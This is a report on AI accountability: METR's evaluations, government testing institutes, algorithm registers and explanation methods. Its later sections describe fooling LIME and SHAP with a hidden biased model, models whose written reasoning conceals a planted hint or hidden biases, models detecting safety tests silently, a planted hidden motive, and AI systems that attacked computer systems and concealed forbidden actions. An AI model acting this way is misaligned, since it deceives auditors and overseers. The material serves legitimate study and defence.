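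Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it privately to a committee responsible for scrutinising AI. He also wrote that the company's reasoning added to concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

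Anthropic's reason for the redactions is partly commercial and partly about safety, and the two are hard to separate. If the redacted methods would help other developers move faster, publishing them could worsen the problem METR was measuring. Anthropic would also want to keep those methods from its competitors.

Byrne's second request largely avoids this problem, because competitors wouldn't see the material unless someone leaked it. It would let elected representatives check how much the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusions, though they would probably need expert help. But his letter asks for the report politely and mentions no penalty for refusing.

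### Whether METR can hold companies to account

Critics can fairly object that METR is too dependent on the companies it evaluates, too small to check them thoroughly and too weak to make them do anything.

METR doesn't depend on the companies for fees, so it could afford to lose a client, unlike an auditor that lives on them. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although Anthropic gave it free tokens to use its models. According to METR's *Updates*, it had raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

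METR depends on developers mostly for access. A developer that dislikes one report can refuse to cooperate on the next, and METR can't do this work elsewhere because only a few companies build frontier models. METR's decisions in May to leave out unflattering claims suggest that this dependence has some effect on what it publishes, even if it hasn't changed the conclusions.

Confidentiality rules also limit what METR's staff can say. In *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR tells employees not to comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information. They may make specific points that public evidence supports, but outside official communications they should avoid blanket statements, such as that no company has a model close to having a certain ability. Companies would be unlikely to share secrets with METR without such rules, but the rules also restrict what some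 of the best-informed outsiders can say about those companies.

The team was short of staff. Two and a half people worked for eleven weeks, which is about half a year of work for one person. They held about 15 interviews, compared with one for the 2025 review, but at least 200 Anthropic employees receive the full risk report. The six people now inside the company should be able to check more, and METR's new funding could pay for others.

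Giving more evaluators more access also creates more places from which secrets could leak. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had mistakenly left exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Such risks could be a reasonable ground for a company to limit access, but a company could also use them as an excuse.

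METR has no authority to demand documents, delay a release or make a company adopt its recommendations. Its influence comes from what it can publish, so it has tried to get better publication terms. Its stated approach to transparency includes the right to disclose whether a company used its redaction rights and whether important findings depended on the redacted information. According to Brinsa, METR had sole control over its methods and conclusions in November.

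Disclosing redactions doesn't give METR any legal power, but it does expose the company to more scrutiny over them. METR's note about the missing evidence led Byrne's committee to ask for the full report. Under the terms of the May pilot, METR could have left out the same material without mentioning it, unless it judged the redactions highly relevant.

METR also needs employees to speak openly. That may have become harder at OpenAI since October, when the company dismissed three safety researchers. One of them says the company objected to how he communicated with METR. METR can only promise confidentiality to the people it interviews, whereas an assessor with legal powers could protect them.

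Even METR's best access falls well short of the highest assurance levels for audits, which would require several years of work or continuous inspection. As with the companies' own reports, bad news from METR is easier to believe than good news. When METR agrees with a company, readers have to consider how much METR could have found if the company had wanted to hide something.

### Testing by governments

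A government institute doesn't need AI companies' money, and it can handle classified information that a company can't share with a nonprofit. Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes in 2023. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute. The American one, part of the standards agency NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025.

Both institutes at first tested models by agreement with the developers. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published reports on what the models could do in areas such as biology and hacking.

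A developer can end a voluntary arrangement whenever it wants. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British institute in September 2026. This raised fears in Britain that the US government alone would review frontier models. Ruberry also describes growing concern about how little the Trump administration has revealed about its AI security framework. If testing moved to the US government, people in other countries might learn less about the models they use.

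The British government has since played down any problem. In a written answer on December 3 (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026), Chris Elmore of the Foreign Office said the institute had strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to ...". The next day, White wrote that Anthropic looked forward to continuing its work with the institute.

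These statements could be true even if the institute never tested the model that Anthropic withheld in September, because it could have tested others. Elmore didn't name the models, describe the institute's access or mention the refusal, so readers can't tell from his answer whether British officials had tested a particular model before its release.

The EU's AI Office is in a stronger position because it can evaluate a model even if the developer objects. But it needs people who know how to test frontier models to make much use of that power. METR gives technical help to the AI Office and is a partner of the British institute, so both public bodies partly rely on the same small nonprofit that companies invite to evaluate their models.

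## Public registers and the participation of affected people

Audits and outside evaluations don't help someone who doesn't know that a system played a part in her case. She could find out from an algorithm register, a public list that describes the algorithmic systems government bodies use. These registers leave out most private companies, so a candidate rejected by a private employer won't find its hiring tool there, though she might find one that a public body uses. The British repository, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, includes online tests for sifting job applicants and tools that assess the risk of reoffending or of fraud in requests for benefit advances.

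### From a system to an entry

The organisation that uses a system normally writes its register entry. In the Netherlands, staff first sort their algorithms into high-risk AI systems, "impactful" algorithms, others worth publishing, and those that qualify for an exemption. The Finance Ministry told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that its staff then draft the descriptions, check them and publish them. The Dutch form has fields for the system's purpose, legal basis, data and way of working, as well as the arguments for and against using it, the role of human staff, and any impact assessments.

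The British form has a short summary for the public and a longer technical part for specialists. Under the *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, a tool that scores people's eligibility for benefits could need a record, as could a council chatbot that answers residents' questions.

Neither country has an outside body verify every entry before publication. The best evidence of the entries' quality comes from the Dutch government's own auditor, which examined 37 entries by ten national organisations. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports that staff had nearly always completed the administrative fields properly. But the field for weighing up the system listed almost only advantages, the field for impact assessments was empty in two-thirds of the entries, and outsiders could not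 understand a third of the entries.

An empty field in a register is hard to interpret. Amsterdam has published more entries in the Algorithm Register than any other municipality, but its entry for shape-recognition software has nothing under "impact assessment". The city may not have done an assessment, may not have needed one, or may have forgotten to mention it.

Purchased software is especially likely to be missing from public registers. Five of the ten organisations had no procedure for registering it, and staff did not always know whether the developer or the user should write the entry.

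### The Dutch and British registers compared

| | Netherlands | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | No general legal duty, but ministries have made promises to parliament | Mandatory under government policy, not a statute |
| Who takes part | National, provincial and local bodies | Central departments and many of their agencies; other public bodies may join |
| Entries | 1,034 in July 2025, 1,450 in June 2026 | 59 in May 2025, 136 by August 2026 |
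| What they may withhold | Details that fraudsters could use or that could harm investigations | Details that could harm safety, law enforcement or commercial interests, or let people game the system |

The Dutch counts come from the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). The British ones come from Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) and an unofficial collection, Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*.

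The Dutch register is much larger than the British one mainly because local governments use it. Bits of Freedom (2025), a digital rights group, counted 1,074 algorithms in September 2025 and found that municipalities used 61% of them. The British requirement doesn't cover councils, although the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* encourages them to take part.

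In 2022 the Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer that it would legally require registration, at least for high-risk algorithms. But state secretary E. van Marum wrote in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025) that a legal duty was not appropriate for the time being, citing promises by ministries and the development of standards that auditors could check. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, had called for compulsory registration two months earlier in *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter* (2025).

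Britain made its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) compulsory for central government without passing a law. The official responsible for its adoption told the Open Government Partnership that agreement in a meeting "doesn't mean teams will immediately submit their ATRS records", so her team had to go from department to department. According to *Designing transparency for government AI*, the government met its end-of-2025 target of publishing records for all the tools within the rules that departments had identified by March that year. Meeting the target doesn't show how many tools the departments had failed to identify.

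#### What is missing

In December 2024 Open State (2024), a Dutch transparency group, estimated that the register contained only 2% of the government's impactful algorithms. Coverage has improved since, but about 140 of the 342 municipalities on the June 2026 dashboard, including Maastricht and Zwolle, still had no published entry. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens has noted that smaller organisations lag because they have few people to spare for this work.

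Public registers omit some of the systems that people most want to know about. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, the agency that now pays these benefits had identified 26 impactful algorithms or groups of algorithms and 20 others by mid-2025, but had published only five. It blamed the delay on new algorithms and a shortage of staff.

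Some omissions from public registers are deliberate. The Dutch Justice Ministry told the Tweede Kamer that its organisations keep internal records of algorithms they withhold to protect criminal investigations. There are good reasons for withholding these, since a fraudster who knows the selection criteria can avoid meeting them. But the public then has to trust the organisations' judgement about the systems that may do people the most harm.

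#### Whether entries lead to anything

Missing register entries have had more visible effects than published ones. Clear cases in which a single entry led to a parliamentary question, a news story or a change to a system are hard to find. Dutch members of parliament, however, passed several motions about the gaps, and ministries responded with publication schedules. According to DG Digitaliseringsbeleid Samenleving en Overheid's *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026), national bodies have until the end of 2026 to register the algorithms they use to select people for checks. In Britain, The Guardian reported in November 2024 that no Whitehall department had registered an AI system since the government announced the requirement.

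Eight days later the newspaper reported that a tool for spotting fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances selected people unevenly by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The evidence came from an internal analysis that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had obtained through a freedom of information request. The tool now has a record in the British repository, but the journalists found the story without one.

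Registers may have more effect inside the organisations that fill them in. Nieuwenhuizen (2025) describes a "disciplinary effect", in which completing the form makes officials take stock of their algorithms and think about the risks. An official who has to name the person responsible for a system may discover that no one is responsible for it.

### What one entry offers a welfare applicant

In a Dutch city, caseworkers use a tool called Avola to help decide whether people qualify for welfare benefits. It applies rules that people wrote from the relevant laws, so it has none of the obscurity of a large neural network. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, examined its entry in the city's own register. A person whose application the city refused could learn the following from it:

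| Her question | What the entry provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Does software play a part in these decisions? | Yes, it supports the caseworker | What it recommended in her case |
| What data does it use? | The names of the datasets | Whether her own records were correct |
| Who decides? | The caseworker has the final say | How much time or freedom the caseworker has to disagree |
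| Which rules does it apply? | The articles of law | How the developer turned them into software |
| Has anyone checked it for harm? | "Yes" for two impact assessments | Who took part, when, and what they found |
| How can I object? | A complaints procedure | How the city handles complaints in practice |

The entry is a reasonable introduction to the system, but she still wouldn't know why the city had refused her. A public register can't contain her personal file, and she can look up the entry only if she knows that Avola was involved. Few people are likely to find the entry by chance, since few end-users in the survey by Smith and colleagues had heard of model cards.

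Van Marum told the Tweede Kamer in November 2025 that if an algorithm selects someone for a fraud check and the check leads to a decision, the decision letter must mention the selection. Preferably, the letter would also link to general information, such as the register entry. He was less sure about explaining why the algorithm had selected that particular person. Agencies would have to pass details from the algorithm to other systems and translate them into simple language, and some might be unable to do this. In July 2026 the government was still waiting for the results of a study before deciding what to tell individuals.

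### Mapping what surrounds the algorithm

De Troya and colleagues wanted to know what people with different kinds of experience could add to the Avola entry. The eight participants were four municipal employees, two researchers from a municipal ombudsman's office (which investigates residents' complaints about the authorities), and one adviser each from Open State and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. The study included no welfare applicants and nobody from the company that built Avola.

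Six of the eight drew maps in two three-hour workshops. Each started from a large printed diagram of the people, software and institutions around Avola, based mostly on the register entry. They spent 40 minutes adding whatever they thought was missing and another 40 comparing notes. The researchers then combined the six versions.

Each group added different things to the map. Municipal staff added the politicians who had commissioned the system and had to approve it. The advisers from civil society added ways to complain outside the municipality, such as through the data protection authority and the courts, and asked whether the impact assessments still applied to the current version of the software. The ombudsman's staff added support organisations and counsellors, and one staff member pointed out that the meeting between resident and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

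The researchers used the combined map for a safety analysis of a kind that engineers developed for industries such as aviation. It starts with a harm to prevent, here a wrongful refusal of benefits, and looks for ways in which the safeguards against it could fail. One chain of failures could go like this:

1. A government database holds out-of-date information about an applicant, so Avola recommends refusing her.
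2. The caseworker assumes that software which "implements the law" must be right, and accepts the recommendation.
3. She complains, but the city treats her case as a one-off. Nobody counts similar errors, so the developer never hears of a pattern.
4. The ombudsman asks how the city tested the software and gets a document that mentions "legal tests" without describing them.
5. She considers going to court, but no one can supply evidence of how often Avola gets things wrong.

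The register entry alone would not have revealed this chain, because it describes the caseworker's final say and the complaints procedure as safeguards without showing what each depends on. The municipality let the researchers read one of the impact assessments, which said errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them.

The scenarios are hypothetical, and the researchers found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights. They had also read internal documents and interviewed staff, so the study can't show what the workshops contributed beyond what any careful investigator with the same access would have found.

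#### People who act for those affected

De Troya and colleagues conclude that registers should serve ombudsmen, civil society organisations, journalists and researchers as well as the general public. Someone may know that a decision has harmed her but need legal or technical help to prove it. The Open Government Partnership reports that members of the public in British research wanted specialists to scrutinise the records on their behalf.

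These specialists have different powers. A Dutch municipality must cooperate with its ombudsman's investigations, whereas a civil society group can only publish, lobby or sue. They also want different information. One member of the ombudsman's staff said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power" and was more interested in how a decision affected the resident than in how the system worked. A register with better technical detail would therefore help the civil society advisers more than the ombudsman.

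Representatives can also miss problems. An ombudsman mostly learns about them from people who complain, and an applicant who assumes the computer was right may never complain. Interviews with people the city had refused might have revealed things that none of the eight participants knew.

### Do registers legitimise the systems they list?

Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen made the best-known case against registers in *Dutch Comfort* (2021), a response to the philosopher Luciano Floridi's praise for the early ones in Amsterdam and Helsinki. They argued that registers can make AI in public services seem normal and uncontroversial, and called this "ethics theater". A tidy entry can focus readers on how well an organisation has documented its system, though whether it should use the system at all may matter more.

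Some later evidence supports them. The government auditor found that organisations mostly recorded the advantages of their algorithms, and de Troya and colleagues warn that merely declaring an impact assessment can give people a false sense of security. The mix of entries can also make government algorithms look more harmless than they are. In June 2026, only 41 Dutch entries described high-risk AI systems, while 757, or just over half, were neither high-risk nor impactful. The British repository lists a mortgage calculator in the same way as a tool for predicting reoffending.

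Even an incomplete register is useful, because nobody can investigate a system without first knowing that it exists. The responsible Dutch minister told the Tweede Kamer in 2023 that she had not wanted to wait until everything was perfect before launching the register. Once the incomplete list was public, members of parliament could complain about its gaps, the auditor could check it, and de Troya and colleagues could use it as a starting point for their research.

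This reply is convincing for readers who have the time and authority to follow up, but weaker for a welfare applicant, who gets the reassurance but lacks the means to check it. Publishing the impact assessments and error rates, instead of just recording "yes" in a box, would answer much of the criticism, although the Avola case suggests that some organisations would first have to start counting their errors.

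The British government has studied whether its records improve public understanding and trust. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* describes an evaluation in March 2026 but gives no results. Trust is an odd measure of success, since an honest entry about a bad system should reduce it.

### Taking part in writing the rules

A register lets people comment on systems that are already in use. They can have more influence while officials are still deciding what companies must do. The EU tried involving people at that stage on a large scale with its code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which includes the documentation form for developers.

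In July 2024 the European Commission invited model developers, companies that build on their models, civil society groups, rightsholders, academics and other experts to apply to help draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting that September. They worked in four groups, which covered transparency and copyright, identifying risks, technical safeguards, and company governance. Independent experts chaired the groups and wrote the text. Participants could comment in writing on each of three drafts, which appeared in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final version followed in July 2025, about two months late.

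The code's treatment of discrimination, which matters particularly for people like the rejected job candidate, changed during drafting. The first draft would have required developers of the most powerful models to assess large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The third draft made this assessment optional. The final code requires these developers to assess four specific risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks, but they have more room to conclude that discrimination isn't one.

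Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, complained in April 2025 that the process favoured large technology companies. Model developers had their own workshops with the chairs. Most other participants joined large online meetings, where they had little chance to speak and mainly submitted questions or voted for questions from others. The two groups argued that access to the chairs had helped companies weaken the code.

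There were practical reasons for the workshops. Developers know which measures are feasible, and a voluntary code does little if they refuse to sign it. But the chairs could have published full records of the discussions, or given civil society groups as much time as developers.

The changes between drafts fit the claim of industry influence but don't prove it. Some safety researchers also wanted the code to concentrate on a few catastrophic risks, and the chairs had to stay within what the AI Act allows. The companies also didn't get everything they wanted. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Organisations representing authors, publishers and musicians said that the final code failed to protect their members' work.

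No one was required to consult rejected candidates or welfare applicants about what they wanted from the code. Civil society organisations could speak for them, and several objected when discrimination was moved from the list of required risks to the optional ones, but the final version did not move it back.

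## How algorithmic explanation methods work and how reliable they are

The EU's AI Act will give many rejected job candidates a right to an explanation. An employer that has to explain a ranking might use a method for computing explanations. Some of these methods change a model's input and record whether and how the output changes. Others use the reasons that a language model writes, or the numbers inside it.

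An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what actually produced the output. An explanation can be clear and persuasive without being faithful, so a reader's satisfaction with it does not show that it is accurate.

### Dividing up a score

The best-known form of feature attribution divides a model's output among the pieces of its input, called features. It uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a group's earnings among members who contribute different amounts. The SHAP method applies this formula to AI models.

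Suppose a hiring tool gives a candidate 90 points, and she wants to know how much her work experience and her skills test each contributed. An applicant with average experience and an average test result would get 50 points. With the candidate's experience only, that applicant would get 60, and with her test result only, 70. That leaves 40 points to explain, but the credit each feature deserves depends on which one the method adds first:

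| Order | Experience adds | Test adds |
|---|---|---|
| Experience first | 60 − 50 = 10 | 90 − 60 = 30 |
| Test first | 90 − 70 = 20 | 70 − 50 = 20 |
| Average | 15 | 25 |

Shapley's solution is to average over every possible order. Experience receives 15 points and the test 25, which add up to the 40 points. For *n* features, the share of feature *i* is:

*share of i = Σ [s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]*

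The sum covers every set *S* of the other features, *s* is the number of features in that set, and *v(S)* is the score when the model has only those features. With two features, the fraction in front of each term is one half, which gives the averages in the table. With 20 features, there are more than a million combinations to score, so SHAP usually estimates the shares from a sample.

The result also depends on the comparison group. If the employer compared the candidate with shortlisted applicants who averaged 85 points, the method would divide only five points, and her experience might count against her.

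The shares of 15 and 25 describe the tool's arithmetic. They don't show what the employer did with the score, or what would happen if her experience changed. With average experience and the same test result, she would score 70, losing 20 points rather than 15. The shares also don't show that experience makes people better at the job, since the tool may have learned to copy recruiters' past preferences.

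The shares also don't show whether the tool is fair, because that requires comparing people. The test would receive 25 points whether it measured a skill the job needs or just fluent English. A tool that gave no weight to sex could still mark women down for career gaps. Attribution would list a career gap as a reason for a low score, but it wouldn't show that women had more gaps.

### Simpler models and small changes

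Another approach is to build a surrogate, a simple model that imitates a complicated one. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, describe how a popular method called LIME builds a new surrogate for each decision. LIME makes many altered copies of an application, gets the tool's output for each, and fits a simple formula to the results, such as a fixed number of points per feature. It looks for the formula that makes this total as small as possible:

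*Σ (tool's output − surrogate's output)² × closeness + complexity*

The closeness term gives more weight to copies that resemble the real application. The complexity term penalizes formulas that use many features, since people can't easily follow long ones.

In the hiring example, if all four scores count equally, the best formula is 47.5 points plus 15 for the candidate's experience and 25 for her test result. It misses each score by 2.5 points because simple addition can't capture the extra points for having both. If the copies closest to her application count for more, the points for experience and the test result move towards 20 and 30.

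Even a small error can matter if the law requires accurate reasons. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) describes the American credit rules, which require a lender that refuses an application to give specific reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the rules, warned that explanations based on approximate models might not meet this standard. Some analysts think many such explanations do comply, but the uncertainty gives lenders a reason to prefer models simple enough to explain directly.

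A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the outcome. Suppose the cut-off is 65 points and a second candidate, with average experience and an average test result, scores 50. She would have scored 70 and made the shortlist with the first candidate's test result, but only 60 with the first candidate's experience. Knowing this is useful to her if she can retake the test.

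If the cut-off were 60, either change would be enough, and the method's designer would have to choose which one to show her. Telling her to gain five years of experience is less helpful than telling her to practise for a test, and telling her to be younger is no help. The advice may also stop working if the employer updates the tool before she reapplies.

### Hiding a biased model from LIME and SHAP

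LIME and SHAP both explain a model by testing it on altered inputs, many of which don't resemble real people. One might describe a 19-year-old with 25 years of work experience. Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest company could exploit this.

The researchers started with three models that discriminated as much as possible, two deciding only by race and one only by gender. They then trained a detector to tell real records from the artificial ones that the explanation methods create. When the detector classified a record as real, the biased model made the decision. Otherwise, a harmless rule based on an unrelated feature made it, so the explanation methods mostly tested the harmless rule.

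They tried this on records of 6,172 Florida criminal defendants from the COMPAS dataset, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. LIME ranked the harmless feature first for every test case in the first two datasets and for 91% in the third. SHAP was somewhat harder to fool. With one harmless feature as a decoy, race or gender no longer ranked first in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset. With two decoys, race no longer ranked first in only 67% of the COMPAS cases and 71% of the communities.

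Modifying the models to fool SHAP also made them less biased. The modified models made the same predictions as the original biased models on only 75% to 91% of real cases, because the detector sometimes misclassified real records as artificial. The models modified to fool LIME matched the originals in every case.

The experiment shows that a company could hide discrimination this way, but it doesn't show that any company has. An auditor with the real records could have detected the discrimination without an explanation method. The COMPAS model rated every African American defendant as high-risk and everyone else as low-risk, so counting its decisions by race would have been enough. Researchers are still developing better defences against this kind of attack on explanation methods, including *SHLIME* (2025).

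### When methods disagree

Explanation methods can also give conflicting answers even when nobody is trying to manipulate them. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method to understand a single prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The data scientists cared most about whether two methods picked the same top features, ranked them in the same order, and agreed on whether each feature raised or lowered the output.

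The researchers turned these concerns into measurements. For example, if two methods' lists of their top five features have three in common, their feature agreement is 3/5, or 0.6. They then compared six methods on four datasets of criminal records, loan applications, news articles and photographs.

Agreement between methods varied widely. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods agreed on which word belonged in each of the top 11 positions less than a tenth of the time. On photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked patches of the image in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. But the rankings from two methods that measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel were almost uncorrelated, at 0.001.

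Krishna and colleagues also showed people pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. In the hiring example, a Shapley calculation gives 15 and 25 points, while removing one feature at a time from the candidate's full application gives 20 and 30. Both are correct answers to slightly different questions. But an employer that runs several methods could show a candidate only the explanation that looks best, and she would have no way to tell.

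*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models to increase agreement between explanation methods, so that developers can control how much the methods disagree. This would spare data scientists some confusion, but it wouldn't guarantee faithful explanations, because two methods can agree and both be wrong.

### What language models write about their answers

A hiring tool built on a language model can explain its output without any of these calculations, because the model can write the explanation itself. Many recent models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps are much easier to read than a list of feature weights, but a model can write a sensible argument for an answer that it reached for some other reason.

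Researchers often test for this by planting a hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models with downloadable weights 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with different hints pointing to a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor believed that answer was correct, and another was that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Young checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint.

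This happened 10,276 times with the five kinds of hint that added text to the question. The written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, but the rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not reliably have higher rates.

Those figures come from using Claude Sonnet 4, another language model, as the judge. It decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Young also used a second procedure, which first searched for telltale words such as "professor" and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models. The two procedures gave quite different results:

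| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the second procedure |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question contain an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
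| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Whether reasoning counts as disclosing the professor hint can depend on the definition of disclosure. Reasoning that mentions the professor but justifies the answer entirely with chemistry would pass a search for the word "professor", but a judge could fairly decide that it hides the professor's influence.

Young cites a 2025 study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when a hint had changed its answer, acknowledged the hint 25% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time, compared with 74.8% in Young's own later test. Young's hints were more explicit, the judging was different, and DeepSeek's model may have changed between the studies. A single percentage is therefore weak evidence of how far to trust a model's reasoning in general. Some of the changed answers may also have been due to chance, in which case the reasoning had no influence to acknowledge.

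People who see only the final answer learn even less. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but part of it could arise because answers to multiple-choice questions are often short. Either way, an employer that keeps only the final answers would lose most of the evidence.

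#### Hidden influences on hiring and loans

Written reasoning can be unfaithful even without artificially planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies on standard test questions, such as a model arguing for the same answer to two opposite questions. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

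*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on decisions much closer to the rejected candidate's case: whom to interview, whose loan to approve and whom to admit to university. The hiring task used 1,336 combinations of a résumé and a job description. Another language model suggested features that might influence the decisions, then created two versions of each application that differed in only one of these features, for example by changing "he" to "she".

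If sex made no difference, a model that changed its decision between the two versions should have favoured the man about as often as the woman. The researchers looked for features where the changes went mostly one way. They counted an influence as hidden if the model cited it as a reason in at most 30% of the responses where the decision changed.

All seven models had at least one hidden influence in the hiring task. Those involving sex and race favoured women and applicants identified as Black on their résumés. The difference was 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points, which would mean about three to five more interviews per 100 applications. One model also favoured applicants who spoke Spanish.

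In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 received two applications that were identical except for a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing too much debt relative to income, and approved the other, saying that a good credit record outweighed the same debt. Either explanation looks reasonable on its own, so a reader who saw only one would struggle to notice that religion may have affected the decision. Over 2,500 applications, Claude approved the versions that mentioned a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision had changed.

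The effects are small, and about a third of the hidden influences across the three tasks had confidence intervals that included zero, so some may not be real. The method also relies on language models to create the applications and judge the reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic influence, so it includes preferences that may be appropriate for some jobs, such as one for Spanish speakers. The study can't show that a particular candidate lost an interview because of her sex, but it does show that the reasons given in her file would not be reliable evidence of whether she did.

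Checking a model's written reasoning for bias is also an unreliable way to tell whether its decisions are biased. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in the written steps and final outputs of five language models. In most cases the correlation between the two was below 0.6. A correlation of 0.6 would leave 64% of the variation in one unexplained by the other, so a model can reach biased decisions through reasoning that looks fair.

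### Reading a network's internal activity

A language model converts words into long lists of numbers called activations, which it processes before producing more words. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the activations represent and how they lead to the output. If they succeeded, people could check a model's written reasoning against the model's internal computation.

The need for such a check is growing. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), from Anthropic, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. It also notes that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as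 AI develops.

Anthropic's team long aimed to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into components and describing how the components interact to produce behaviour. According to Lindsey, it has moved over the past year towards work that could improve safety now or within about 18 months. One reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and people need to understand why. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

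Some newer tools translate internal activity into ordinary language. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that uses three copies of a language model:

1. The first copy processes some text as usual, and researchers record its activations.
2. The second turns an activation into a written description.
3. The third tries to rebuild the original activation from the description alone.

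Training rewards the second and third copies when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original, so researchers can improve the descriptions without already knowing what an activation means. A close match shows that the description carries information about the activation, but not that every sentence in it is true. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, though they found that the descriptions became more informative during training.

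Anthropic used the method to look for signs that Claude recognised a safety test without mentioning it. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, the descriptions contained such signs 16% of the time, although Claude's written reasoning never did. The figure was 26% on a popular set of coding problems and below 1% in conversations with real users, so the method was not just finding such signs everywhere. This matters for safety testing because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

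In another experiment, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motive that led to dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An auditor had to identify the motive without seeing the training data that produced it. The auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the new method, compared with less than 3% with other tools. It still failed most of the time, and the experiment tested only a motive that Anthropic had planted.

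The descriptions can also be wrong. They sometimes include details that were not in the text the model had read, such as a white jacket. Researchers can catch these errors by checking the original text, but they cannot check claims about the model's reasoning this way. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and tries to confirm them by other means. The method also takes too much computation to run on every word of a long conversation, since it generates hundreds of word fragments for each activation.

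Despite these problems, Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before deployment. Lindsey argues that it is more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect a model's activations directly because written reasoning may become less informative.

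## Institutional mechanisms and explanation methods compared

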